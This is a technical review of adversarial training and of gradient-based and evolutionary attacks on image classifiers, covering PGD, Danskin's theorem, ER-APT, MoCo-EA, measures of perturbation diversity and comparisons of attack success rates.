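An invented loss with one weight, $L = \theta\delta - \delta^2$, peaks at $\delta = 0.2$ when $\theta = 0.4$, with a value of 0.04. If the weight rises to 0.5, the peak moves to $\delta = 0.25$ and the worst-case loss becomes 0.0625. Holding $\delta$ at 0.2 gives 0.06 instead. This error of 0.0025 shrinks with the square of the weight change, so for small updates, holding $\delta$ fixed gives the correct slope with respect to $\theta$, which is 0.2. A weaker perturbation, $\delta = 0.1$, has a slope of 0.1, so averaging the two gives 0.15 rather than the worst-case slope of 0.2.

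Neural networks don't fully meet the theorem's conditions. Many use ReLU, the function $\max(0, z)$, which has a kink at zero. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks take up so little of the space that training will never land exactly on one. A more serious problem is that PGD may stop at a local peak. Mądry and colleagues then apply the theorem to a smaller region where that peak is the highest point. The update lowers the worst loss in that region, but not necessarily in the rest of the budget. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concedes that the theorem "does not strictly apply" when PGD only approximates the maximum, but defends adversarial training because it works in practice.

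### PGD as a stand-in for all gradient attacks

The case for training on one example per input also requires PGD to get close to the maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients, will do much better than PGD. If so, a model trained to resist PGD should also resist other first-order attacks. They compare this with cryptography, which protects against attackers with limited computing time, though here the limit is on the information the attacker uses. ER-APT computes only losses and gradients, so if the conjecture holds, it should find little that PGD misses.

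Their own tests support the claim. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 20 restarts of 100-step PGD reduced a PGD-trained network's accuracy to 89.3%. FGSM reduced it to 95.6%, and PGD with a different loss function reduced it to 94.0%.

Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018) then found a gradient attack that did somewhat better, described in *Distributionally Adversarial Attack*. It perturbs many images together, and each image's update depends on the others. A single run reduced the MNIST model's accuracy to about 90.5%, compared with about 92.5% for PGD. With 50 restarts, it reduced accuracy to 88.7%, compared with 89.3% for PGD with 20 restarts. The conjecture is therefore a good approximation for this model, though not exactly true.

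A harder problem is that training changes the loss the attack tries to maximize. When Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples, it classified 95.1% of FGSM-perturbed test images correctly and 0.0% of PGD-perturbed ones. They explain that FGSM produces a very restricted set of examples, which the network can overfit. The low loss under FGSM meant only that FGSM no longer found the harmful perturbations. They saw no such collapse after PGD training, but a general argument that extends results from PGD to all first-order attacks has to hold at the end of training as well as at the start.

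### The linear classifier

For a linear classifier there is no doubt about the maximum. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the model predict the sign of $w \cdot x + b$. The margin $m = y(w \cdot x + b)$ is positive when the prediction is right, and the loss falls as the margin grows. A perturbation changes the margin by $y\,w\cdot\delta$. Each pixel contributes separately, so the attacker does best by moving every pixel the full distance in its harmful direction:

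$$\delta_j^* = -\varepsilon\, y\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j), \qquad m_{\text{worst}} = m - \varepsilon \sum_j |w_j|$$

The gradient has the same signs everywhere in the box, so FGSM finds this point in one step. If no weight is zero, this point is the only maximum.

Suppose that $w = (3, -1)$, $y = +1$, the budget is 0.10 and the original margin is 0.30. The four corners of the box give these margins:

| Perturbation | Margin | Prediction |
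|---|---|---|
| (−0.10, 0.10) | −0.10 | wrong |
| (−0.10, −0.10) | 0.10 | right |
| (0.10, 0.10) | 0.50 | right |
| (0.10, −0.10) | 0.70 | right |

A population of all four corners is as spread out as the box allows, but its average margin is 0.30, the same as the clean image's. If the loss decreases linearly with the margin, training on this population is the same as training on the clean image. Cross-entropy is curved, so the population would still have some effect, but much less than the worst corner alone.

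Varying the perturbations weakens them more as the number of pixels grows. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If their weights are all of equal size, the worst perturbation changes the margin $\sqrt{3 \times 3072} = 96$ times as much as a typical random one. A perturbation that differs in sign from the worst one at a tenth of the values has a fifth less effect.

Nonlinear networks can be nearly linear over a short distance. Mądry and colleagues found that for small budgets the loss is often linear enough that FGSM's output is close to PGD's. ER-APT trains with a budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual one for CIFAR-10. Jia and colleagues argue that the loss of a vision-language model is nonlinear even locally, so following a single gradient may not reach the local maximum. If the loss is nearly linear at 1/255, using a population of adversarial examples adds little.

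### When the attack misses the maximum

*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a one-dimensional example of what can go wrong if they are right. It uses a one-layer ReLU network, squared loss and a single data point with input 0 and target 0. A loss of this kind is

$$L = \max(0,\, \theta x')^2, \qquad -1 \le x' \le 1$$

where $x'$ is the perturbed input. If $\theta = 1$, the worst input is $x' = 1$, where the gradient with respect to the weight is 2. The point $x' = 0$ also looks like a solution to a gradient attack, because the loss is flat there. But its gradient with respect to the weight is zero, so training on it changes nothing.

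In this version of the loss, the left half of the range is flat. A PGD run that starts there never moves, while one that starts in the right half reaches the maximum. A random start therefore fails half the time, but the probability that nine independent starts all fail is 1/512, so restarts are enough here. Evolution would have an advantage only if good starting points were rare and selection or crossover could lead towards them.

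This is a reason to start the search from many points, but not to train on many perturbations. Once the search is over, Danskin's theorem still supports training on the one with the highest loss, so the rest of the population is no longer needed.

### When several perturbations nearly tie

Danskin's theorem also covers the case in which several perturbations reach the maximum. Let $\Delta^*$ be the set of them. If the weights move in direction $h$, the worst-case loss changes at the rate

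$$\varphi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta \in \Delta^*}\; h \cdot \nabla_\theta L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

When several perturbations tie for the highest loss, a training step lowers the worst-case loss only if it lowers the loss at every one of them. Mądry and colleagues state as a corollary that a step against the gradient at any one of them lowers the worst-case loss, but their proof shows that a step along that gradient raises it. The opposite step must then lower it if there is a single maximum, but with a tie both steps can raise it. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample to the corollary in which the worst-case loss rises whatever the learning rate.

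A near-tie in loss can cause the same problem. Suppose a model has two weights, and two perturbations of the same image, A and B, have losses of 1.00 and 0.99. Let the gradients with respect to the weights be (4, 1) at A and (−2, 1) at B, and let the learning rate be 0.02. Training on A alone changes the weights by (−0.08, −0.02), which lowers the loss at A by 0.34 but raises the loss at B by 0.14.

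| Gradient used for the update | Loss at A | Loss at B | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| A alone | 0.66 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Plain average of A and B | 0.90 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| One third A, two thirds B | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

An update computed from both examples can lower both losses, but only if the examples are weighted correctly. Weighting them equally still raises the worst-case loss slightly, though less than using A alone. Because the two losses are nearly but not exactly tied, an update from A alone would also have avoided raising the worst-case loss if the learning rate had been below about 0.0014.

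Later visits to an image can also correct for training on only one example at a time. After the update from A, the worst perturbation is B. If the next two visits train on B, the losses become 0.94 and 0.93, the same as after three updates with the one-third and two-thirds weights. Mądry and colleagues argue similarly against running several restarts for each batch, because PGD draws a new starting point the next time the image is used. The correction works only if PGD finds B once B is the worst perturbation and the gradients change little between visits. Updates from other images also change the model's weights in the meantime. Training on a population at each visit is therefore most useful when each image is used only a few times or the steps are large.

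Near-ties are probably common, since PGD runs on the same image tend to end at different points with similar losses. This finding supports the first-order conjecture, but it also weakens the case for training on only one example per input. However, a near-tie does harm only if the two examples' gradients with respect to the weights conflict. If B's gradient had been (3, 1), training on A would have lowered both losses, however much the two perturbations differed in their pixels. ER-APT's fitness score does not account for such conflicts.

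Latorre and colleagues propose a training method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), that combines the gradients at several perturbations. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster early in training with DDi than with PGD, and training was more stable. But PGD did better on networks that combine ReLU with batch normalization, a common way of rescaling a network's internal values. Latorre and colleagues write that current theory cannot explain why.

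DDi also produced a misleading result on text. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on film reviews and attacked them by substituting words. Under one of these attacks, PWWS, accuracy was 61.07% after DDi training, 26.70% after PGD training and 20.42% after ordinary training. They traced most of the gain to a step in DDi that rescales the gradient during training. This step made the model almost completely confident in every answer, which left little signal to guide the attacks. Ordinary training with the same rescaling reached 53.03% without any adversarial examples. Most of the apparent robustness disappeared once they corrected the model's confidence.

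### Average loss and maximum loss

A population of $N$ perturbations allows at least two training objectives. One minimizes the highest loss in the population, and the other minimizes the average. They are related by

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\delta_i) \;\le\; \max_{i} L(\delta_i) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\delta)$$

and can prefer different models. Suppose that three perturbations cause losses of 0.90, 0.10 and 0.10 on one model and 0.60 each on another. The first model has the lower average, 0.37 against 0.60. But in a two-class problem, where a loss above about 0.69 means a mistake, one of the three perturbations fools it and none fools the other model. A very low average does rule out mistakes within the population. Cross-entropy is never negative, so the highest of three losses is at most three times their average, and an average below 0.23 keeps all three under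 0.69.

Jia and colleagues switch between the two objectives. Their attack formula takes the maximum loss over the evolved population, while their formula for updating the prompts minimizes the average. Their formula for the whole method puts a maximum in front of the average. If the population is fixed, that maximum has no effect, because the average already includes every member. If the maximum is over whole populations, the best choice is $N$ copies of the single perturbation with the highest loss, which leaves no diversity.

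ER-APT's training objective falls between the two because it averages the loss over only the top third of the last generation. This average is close to the maximum when the survivors are nearly identical, but if their losses differ a lot, it gives much of its weight to perturbations that are not the worst.

Danskin's theorem also requires the attack to maximize the same function that training minimizes. The method does not meet this requirement, because its fitness score measures the loss against the correct label, while the adversarial part of the training loss measures how much the model's output differs between the clean and perturbed images.

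### Attacks not used in training

Jia and colleagues also argue that training on PGD examples overfits the model to one pattern of attack. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, develop this argument more fully. They replace the single perturbation with a probability distribution $p$ over perturbations, and train the model to lower the expected loss under the worst distribution. They point out that on its own this changes nothing, since an average cannot exceed the maximum and the worst distribution puts all its probability on the worst perturbation. So they add a reward for spread:

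$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim p}\left[L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right] + \lambda H(p)$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the distribution, which is larger when the probability is more spread out, and $\lambda$ is the weight on this entropy.

If there were only two possible perturbations, with losses of 1.00 and 0.90, the best distribution would give each a probability proportional to $\exp(L/\lambda)$, where $L$ is its loss. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the probabilities are 73% and 27%. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the perturbation with the higher loss gets more than 99.99%. GenAttack's softmax selection has the same form, with temperature in place of $\lambda$.

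Dong, Deng and colleagues prove a version of Danskin's theorem for this objective, showing that if there is a single best distribution, the correct training gradient is the average gradient over perturbations drawn from it. Training on many examples per input is therefore correct for this objective, which differs from minimizing the worst-case loss. They want this objective because they expect other attacks to find examples where the distribution has high probability, which is plausible but not part of the theorem.

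The argument is weaker than it sounds for attacks with the same budget. If the true worst-case loss is low, every such attack fails, whether or not training used it. An unseen attack can succeed only if some harmful perturbations remain, either because the training attack missed them or because training did not remove them, so the argument again depends on missed maxima and ties.

A low worst-case loss inside one box guarantees nothing outside it, so it does not ensure robustness to attacks with a larger budget or a different norm. ER-APT clips every perturbation to the same $\ell_\infty$ box as PGD, so its population contains no examples outside that box.

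### Connected regions in ReLU networks

Kim and colleagues use ReLU networks to argue that we should expect the connectivity behind MoCo-EA. Each ReLU neuron outputs zero when it is off and passes its input through unchanged when it is on. The points where neurons switch divide the space of images into convex regions with flat sides. Within each region no neuron switches, so the whole network is a linear function plus a constant.

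If two successful perturbations lie in the same region, the straight line between them stays in that region. Every point on the line also succeeds if both perturbations lead to the same wrong label, but some points may fail if the wrong labels differ. For example, suppose that within one region the score for "truck" is $s$, the score for "dog" is $-s$, and the score for the correct label, "cat", is always 0.5. The model answers "truck" at $s = 1$ and "dog" at $s = -1$, but it correctly answers "cat" when $s$ is between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, and any path within the region from one perturbation to the other has to cross that band.

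If the two perturbations lie in different regions, the argument uses the sides that neighbouring regions share. The network's output is continuous across these sides, so if the model clearly misclassifies a point on one, it also misclassifies nearby points in both regions. Repeating this from region to region could build a long connected set of successful perturbations. But each step needs a misclassified point on the next shared side, which the argument does not guarantee. Kim and colleagues call it "a geometric intuition, rather than a formal proof", and leave networks without ReLU to future work. They found such paths in their ImageNet experiments, but those experiments use a vision transformer, whose attention layers are not piecewise linear.

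The same geometry limits crossover. Within one linear region, cross-entropy is a convex function of the perturbation, so the loss at any point on the line segment between two perturbations is at most the higher of the losses at its ends. Linear crossover there can produce a child that differs from both parents, but not one with a higher loss than the stronger parent. A child can beat both parents only if the segment passes through another region or the child lies off the segment, as it can in MoCo-EA.

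## Measurements of how varied adversarial examples are

Jia and colleagues built ER-APT on the premise that PGD examples lack diversity because each follows a single gradient direction. Researchers can test this claim for PGD with restarts by comparing the endpoints of different runs. Measurements show that these endpoints are usually far apart in pixel values, but it is less clear that they affect the model differently.

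### Distances and angles between PGD endpoints

The 100,000-restart experiment by Mądry and colleagues covered five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, with both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. For each image and network, the final losses fell within a narrow range, but the endpoints were spread out. Their pairwise $\ell_2$ distances were close to the expected distance between two random points within the perturbation budget, and the angles between them were close to 90°.

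That expected distance is easy to work out. If two perturbations $\delta$ and $\delta'$ are uniformly random within an $\ell_\infty$ budget and have $d$ colour values each, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta-\delta'\|_2^2 = \tfrac{2}{3}\,d\,\varepsilon^2$$

For a CIFAR-10 image, with $d = 3072$ and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the distance is about 1.42 when colour values run from 0 to 1.

Some of the perturbations had a negative inner product with the gradient at the clean image, so they pointed partly away from it. This counts against the idea that PGD keeps returning to one direction. But Mądry and colleagues found that perturbations followed that gradient less closely as they grew larger, so PGD may stay closer to a single direction within ER-APT's smaller perturbation budget.

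Dong, Deng and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They attacked an ordinarily trained model with randomly restarted PGD and with samples from the learned distributions they use for training. Over 100 test images, the average distance between two perturbations of the same image was 1.56 for PGD and 1.95 for the learned distributions. In a two-dimensional plot for a few images, the PGD examples clustered together, while the samples from the learned distributions were scattered.

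The two results are compatible because their baselines differ. The table shows the distances on one scale, on the assumption that Dong, Deng and colleagues used CIFAR-10 images and their usual budget of 8/255 for this test. The three reference distances are calculated values that don't account for the clipping that keeps each image valid.

| Pair of perturbations | $\ell_2$ distance |
|---|---|
| Two random points in the budget | 1.42 |
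| Two PGD endpoints | 1.56 |
| Two samples from a learned distribution | 1.95 |
| Two random corners of the budget | 2.46 |
| Two opposite corners | 3.48 |

PGD's endpoints are slightly farther apart than random points, as Mądry and colleagues' result suggests. Samples from the learned distributions are 25% farther apart than PGD's endpoints, which is possible because points near the box's corners can be farther apart than points near its center. The clump in the plot is probably misleading, since two dimensions can show only a small part of how perturbations with 3,072 values differ.

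It is also unclear how much the extra 25% matters. Each learned distribution has a mean and a standard deviation for every colour value and draws the values independently, so a sample is one learned pattern with separate noise on each value. The entropy bonus encourages that noise wherever it barely worsens the loss, including on pixels that the model hardly uses. The samples can therefore be far apart without exploiting different weaknesses.

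The extra spread barely changed the attack's strength. A PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model had 50.03% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 49.97% under the learned distributions.

### Spread in the model's outputs

Dong, Deng and colleagues also write that PGD examples from random restarts probably lie close together, and cite an early version of *Diversity Can Be Transferred* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020). But Tashiro and colleagues measured the starting points of attacks, not the finished examples, and used distance between the model's class scores instead of between pixels. They took 100 CIFAR-10 images and an adversarially trained model, and produced ten starting points per image with each of three methods.

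| How the starting points were made | Mean distance between class scores |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random within the budget | 0.38 |
| Two steps of PGD from a random point | 0.43 |
| Two steps of output diversification | 6.41 |

Output diversification, the paper's own method, gives each class a random weight between −1 and 1, then takes gradient steps that raise the weighted sum of the class scores. One start might push the scores for "dog" and "ship" up and the score for "frog" down, while another does the reverse. An ordinary attack then continues from the input these steps produce.

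Random starting points are about 1.42 apart in pixels, yet the model gives them almost the same scores. Two PGD steps barely change this, presumably because every run is designed to lower the score of the same correct label. This measurement is the closest to ER-APT's situation, since ER-APT also starts from random points and takes two gradient steps. It partly supports the complaint about PGD, at least for very short runs. But ER-APT takes the same kind of step, so the model's scores may be just as similar across its population. CLIP has had no adversarial training before ER-APT's prompts are added, so its scores may vary more than those of Tashiro and colleagues' model.

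Output spread also seems to help attacks. Tashiro and colleagues compared ordinary PGD with a version that used its first two gradient steps for output diversification, with no evolutionary search. Both attacks had 20 restarts of 20 steps. Ordinary PGD reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model to 46.06%, and the diversified version reduced it to 44.45%. The advantage appeared only over several restarts. The first diversified run was sometimes worse than an ordinary one because a random direction can lead to a poor local maximum.

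### Between two perturbations

Linear crossover assumes that the space between two good perturbations is worth searching. Mądry and colleagues also measured the loss along the straight line between two PGD endpoints. It was highest at the ends and lower by a constant factor in the middle, but everywhere well above the loss at a random point. A child of two finished PGD perturbations would therefore be weaker than either parent. In ER-APT, the parents have taken only one gradient step and the child takes another, so the child may not stay weaker than its parents.

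A child example that is weaker than its parents can still fool the model. Kim and colleagues tested this with 25 cases in each of three settings: one image, two images of the same class, and two images of different classes. They generated two endpoints with 40-step PGD, running it twice on the single image or once on each of the two images. They then optimized a Bézier curve between the endpoints for 30 steps and checked 50 points along it. With two images, a point counted as a success only if it fooled the model on both. They repeated the test on ImageNet with straight lines.

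| Setting | Norm | Curve, CIFAR-10 | Curve, ImageNet | Straight line, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image | $\ell_\infty$ | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| | $\ell_2$ | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| | $\ell_1$ | 99.9% | 100.0% | 97.6% |
| Two images, same class | $\ell_\infty$ | 97.0% | 98.9% | 35.0% |
| | $\ell_2$ | 95.4% | 98.6% | 37.4% |
| | $\ell_1$ | 62.3% | 99.7% | 29.0% |
| Two images, different classes | $\ell_\infty$ | 96.0% | 99.0% | 33.5% |
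| | $\ell_2$ | 94.9% | 98.6% | 35.1% |
| | $\ell_1$ | 77.9% | 99.8% | 11.8% |

Kim and colleagues conclude from the straight-line results that connectivity "is not a trivial consequence of interpolation". But for one image, linear crossover between two successful perturbations would nearly always have produced another successful one.

This fits the dip that Mądry and colleagues found. If the loss is 20 at both ends and 10 in the middle, the model still gives the correct label a probability below 0.01% at the midpoint. But both of Kim and colleagues' networks had only ordinary training, and adversarial training considerably lowers the loss at PGD's endpoints. If the loss were 1.2 at the ends and 0.6 in the middle, the model would give the correct label a probability of 55% at the midpoint and so classify that image correctly. The images were also limited to cats and dogs from CIFAR-10 and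 Egyptian cats and Labrador retrievers from ImageNet.

Straight lines between two images score low mostly because a perturbation made for one image seldom works on the other, so even the endpoints usually fail the two-image test. In the same-class setting under $\ell_\infty$, 66.9% of the points fooled the model on the first image, 68.0% on the second and 35.0% on both, which means 99.9% fooled it on at least one (66.9 + 68.0 − 35.0). Near each end, the perturbation works on the image it was made for, and in roughly the middle third it works on both.

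The near-perfect curves have a complication of their own. The optimizer can move each value of the control point by about 0.01 per step, or 0.30 over 30 steps, which is 19 times the ImageNet budget of 4/255. Take a pixel whose change is $-\varepsilon$ at one end and $+\varepsilon$ at the other, and suppose that the control point reaches $5\varepsilon$. Before clipping, its value along the curve is

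$$-(1-t)^2\varepsilon + 10\,t(1-t)\,\varepsilon + t^2\varepsilon$$

This reaches $\varepsilon$ at $t = 0.2$ and never falls below it again, so clipping holds the pixel at exactly $+\varepsilon$ for the last four fifths of the curve. If many pixels behave this way, most of the curve is nearly a single perturbation, optimized to fool the model on both images. The success rates would be just as high, but they would be little evidence of variety.

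Connectivity is also common between inputs that look nothing alike. Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, studied pairs of images that a network assigns to the same class, with no limit on the distance between them. In one example, they connected a real photograph of a golf ball to a photograph of a revolver altered so that the network labelled it "golf ball".

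Their method starts with the straight line between the two images and finds the blended image where the loss for the shared label is highest. It then adjusts that image by gradient descent, moving only at right angles to the line, until the loss is low. The new path runs from the first image through the adjusted one to the second. For two real photographs, a change of a few percent to the blended image was usually enough. Paths to adversarial images had further loss peaks, so the method had to repeat the procedure on each half of the path.

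Vrabel and colleagues took 5,000 pairs of real ImageNet images and 5,000 pairs of one real and one adversarial image, and measured the highest loss along the straight line between the images in each pair. The median was 1.79 for the real pairs and 5.99 for the mixed pairs, which means the network gave the shared label a probability of about 17% and 0.25%, respectively, at the worst point on the line. Yet they found a low-loss path for every pair they tried to connect. They even connected synthetic inputs in an untrained network, and conjecture that such paths are a general feature of high-dimensional spaces. Their proof sketch assumes that the network's outputs in neighbouring small regions are independent, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

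A path between two perturbations is therefore weak evidence that they are alike or that a search between them will find anything new. Vrabel and colleagues did not test pairs of adversarial images or restrict the path to a small budget, so their barrier heights are not direct evidence about crossover in ER-APT or MoCo-EA.

### Transfer between images

Kim and colleagues also tested whether points on their curves fool the model on photographs that played no part in making them. On CIFAR-10, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget and a curve built on one image, they report three figures:

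- An endpoint fooled the model on 20.3% of new images, averaged over the two endpoints.
- At least one of the 50 curve points did so on 34.7%.
- For 8.6% of the images, a curve point succeeded where both endpoints had failed.

The first two figures are not comparable, because one is an average over single perturbations and the other gives the attacker 50 tries. If curve points succeeded on 34.7% of images, including 8.6% on which both endpoints had failed, then at least one endpoint succeeded on the other 26.1%. Counting an image as a success when either endpoint works, instead of averaging the two endpoints, therefore narrows the 14.4-point gap by at least 5.8 points.

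The paper also reports that an average of 12.7 of the 50 curve points worked on each image. This gives an average success rate of 25.4% per point, which is a fairer figure for comparison.

| | One perturbation, on average | Any in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Two PGD endpoints | 20.3% | at least 26.1% |
| 50 curve points | 25.4% | 34.7% |

A typical curve point transfers better than a typical endpoint, by about five percentage points. Kim and colleagues suggest that the curve passes through flatter regions where perturbations work more generally. More optimization might also explain the difference, since the curve took 600 gradient evaluations (30 steps with 20 sampled points each), compared with 40 for each endpoint.

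The table also gives some evidence about variety. Adding a second endpoint to the first raised the share of images fooled by at least 5.8 percentage points, while adding 49 curve points to one curve point raised it by 9.3. The curve points are individually stronger, but they fool largely the same images, as they would if clipping had made many of them nearly identical. The experiment did not include a control with 50 PGD endpoints from independent restarts, tested on the same new images.

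The overlap was even greater when Kim and colleagues optimized the curve on 25 extra images of the same class. A single point then fooled the model on about 54% of the test images on average, and all 50 points together fooled it on about 58%. The endpoints still fooled it on 18.2%, because they weren't optimized on the extra images. Most of the improvement therefore comes from training one perturbation on many images.

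There was little transfer to compare on ImageNet. In the same single-image setting, endpoints succeeded on 1.0% of new images and at least one curve point succeeded on 3.5%, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points.

### What each yardstick misses

These experiments define variety in several ways, and a set of perturbations can score well by one definition and badly by another. One can also count the different wrong labels that the perturbations cause.

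| Yardstick | What a high score shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | The perturbations change the image differently | Whether the model responds to the differences |
| Angle | The perturbations have little in common overall | A small shared part that does all the damage |
| Number of wrong labels | The model makes different mistakes | Different routes to the same mistake |
| Spread of features or outputs | The model responds differently | Whether the responses include any mistakes |
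| Transfer between images | A perturbation works broadly | Whether the set contains more than one such perturbation |

Pixel distances also depend on the size of the image and the budget. Two random perturbations are 1.42 apart on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but about 4.97 apart on a 224 by 224 ImageNet photograph at 4/255. Even when image size and budget are fixed, very different pairs of perturbations can be the same distance apart. The 1.56 for PGD could come from perturbations at right angles to each other with typical changes of 0.63 of the budget, or from perturbations that use the whole budget at every pixel and are separated by an angle of 53°.

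Angles are hard to interpret because almost any two unrelated directions in 3,072 dimensions are close to perpendicular. Suppose that two full-size perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image each have a cosine of 0.2 with the same harmful direction and are otherwise unrelated. The angle between them is about 88°, yet they exploit the same weakness. On a linear classifier with weights of equal size, each would have a fifth of the effect of the worst perturbation and 11 times the effect of a typical random one of the same length. PGD endpoints at right angles could also share a weakness, so Mądry and colleagues' result does not rule out the kind of similarity that matters to a defender.

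Counting distinct wrong labels reflects the model's behavior more closely, but it is a coarse measure because each CIFAR-10 image has only nine possible wrong labels. If the top two scores are 5.01 for "truck" and 5.00 for "dog", both wrong, a tiny change can switch the prediction, so two nearly identical perturbations may count as two kinds of mistake.

Feature spread measures variety at a level between pixels and labels, using the distance between a network's internal values for different inputs. The result depends on which layer the researcher chooses. The output distances that Tashiro and colleagues measured similarly depend on the scale of the model's class scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten would make the distances ten times as large without changing the model's answers. Their 6.41 can therefore be interpreted only by comparison with the 0.38 and 0.43 from the same model.

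In adversarial training, a second example adds the most when its gradient with respect to the weights conflicts with the first example's gradient. The angle between the two gradients would measure this directly, but would require a separate backward pass for each example.

The ER-APT attack ranks perturbations only by loss, so it does not measure diversity in any of these ways. Higher robustness after training would not show that the examples are more varied, because stronger examples could also produce it. A direct test would compare the diversity of ER-APT's final perturbations with that of the best three from nine PGD runs, measured by wrong label, weight gradient and distance.

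## Attack experiments: what hybrids find that gradient attacks miss

A varied population helps an attacker only if it fools the model on images where gradient attacks fail. Most published tests of hybrids do not show whether this happens, because they compare the hybrid with evolutionary attacks that do not use gradients, or with gradient attacks on a model whose gradients are unusable. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which allows a better comparison, the best-tested hybrid does about as well as PGD with restarts.

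### Ordinary networks

Kim and colleagues first ran MoCo-EA on networks with ordinary training and compared it with their gradient-free evolutionary baseline. MoCo-EA succeeded on every image under all three norms.

| Budget | Baseline, CIFAR-10 | Baseline, ImageNet | MoCo-EA, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 93.3% | 83.3% | 100% |
| $\ell_2$ | 6.7% | 13.3% | 100% |
| $\ell_1$ | 56.7% | 33.3% | 100% |

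The percentages are consistent with a sample of 30 images, where 6.7% would be two successes. A perfect score on such networks is also unremarkable for an attack that uses gradients. *DAASH* (Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025) excludes undefended models from its tests because existing attacks break them easily.

Changing the population size is more informative. With 15, 30 or 45 members, MoCo-EA still succeeded every time on CIFAR-10, and under $\ell_\infty$ it needed 1.9, 1.7 and 1.7 generations on average. The baseline's success rate under the same budget rose from 76.7% with 15 members to 96.7% with 45. A larger and presumably more varied population therefore helped the baseline, which uses no gradients, but made almost no difference to MoCo-EA. This fits the suspicion that the gradient steps inside Bézier crossover account for most of MoCo-EA's success, although these images may have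 been too easy to attack for a benefit from variety to show.

### An adversarially trained network

Kim and colleagues then compared MoCo-EA with four gradient-based attacks on two datasets, with two settings for each. MI-FGSM is an iterated FGSM with momentum. Adaptive AutoAttack is a later method that chooses restart directions and effort separately for each image. The table gives attack success rates under $\ell_\infty$ budgets.

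| Model | Images | PGD | MI-FGSM | AutoAttack | Adaptive AutoAttack | MoCo-EA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 8,703 | 39.6% | 38.7% | 40.3% | 39.1% | 40.5% |
| CIFAR-10, rounded input | 7,510 | 13.5% | 13.3% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 53.8% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 100 | 38% | 38% | 38% | 43% | 47% |
| ImageNet, rounded input | 100 | 17% | 17% | 17% | 16% | 32% |

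In the first row, MoCo-EA leads AutoAttack by 0.2 percentage points, or about 17 images. Because the paper rounds its figures to one decimal place, the true gap could be from 9 to 26 images. MoCo-EA leads PGD by about 78 images. Kim and colleagues call the gain over AutoAttack modest.

But AutoAttack seems to have been weaker than usual in this run. The network is a publicly released ResNet-50, and AutoAttack's original evaluation included a checkpoint from the same release at the same budget of 8/255. That checkpoint correctly classified 8,703 of the 10,000 clean test images, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy from 87.03% to 49.25%. AutoAttack therefore succeeded on 43.4% of the correctly classified images, compared with 40.3% in Kim and colleagues' run.

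*Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared several other attacks on what is evidently the same network, since its figure for AutoAttack is also 49.25%. The next table converts Kim and colleagues' success rates into robust accuracy so that both sets of results are on one scale.

| Attack | Reported by | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | Kim and colleagues | 52.6% |
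| AutoAttack | Kim and colleagues | 52.0% |
| PGD, 10 restarts of 100 steps | Mao and colleagues | 51.95% |
| MoCo-EA | Kim and colleagues | 51.8% |
| PGD with output-diversified starts | Mao and colleagues | 49.37% |
| AutoAttack | Mao and colleagues | 49.25% |
| Composite Adversarial Attack | Mao and colleagues | 49.18% |

On this scale, MoCo-EA leaves about 250 more images correctly classified than AutoAttack at its published strength, and about 240 more than PGD with diversified starts, which uses no evolutionary search. The model's accuracy under MoCo-EA is 51.8%, almost the same as the 51.72% under AutoAttack's cross-entropy version of PGD when run alone in the original evaluation. The results may be similar because Bézier crossover also works by increasing the cross-entropy loss.

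The ImageNet rows look more favourable, with a lead over AutoAttack of nine images on the adversarially trained model and fifteen on the rounded one. But PGD, MI-FGSM and AutoAttack all score 38% in one setting and 17% in the other, which is suspicious because they differ a good deal in strength. Kim and colleagues state that they attacked only correctly classified images for CIFAR-10, but for ImageNet they say only that they sampled 100 validation images at random. If they kept images the model already misclassified, those could account for most of the tied scores. Their ordinary vision transformer, for instance, misclassifies 15.6% of ImageNet's validation images without any attack or rounding.

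AutoAttack's 38% success rate against the adversarially trained model also looks low. In AutoAttack's original evaluation, an ImageNet network from the same public release misclassified 36.6% of images before any attack, and AutoAttack then caused it to misclassify 56% of the rest at the same budget of 4/255. Kim and colleagues may have used a different checkpoint from that release.

### When rounding removes the gradient

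In the second setting, the model rounds each colour value to the nearest fifth before classifying the image, so 0.28 becomes 0.2. The rounding function is flat between its jumps, so backpropagation through it gives a gradient of zero. PGD therefore stays at its random starting point, and its 13.5% success rate is presumably that of random noise.

Noise can succeed because rounding sometimes magnifies it. Rounded values jump at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the perturbation budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. If colour values are spread evenly, about 31% lie close enough to a jump for a perturbation to push them across. Uniform random noise pushes about a quarter of those across, or 8% of all values. Each value that crosses changes by 0.2 in the network's input, more than six times the budget.

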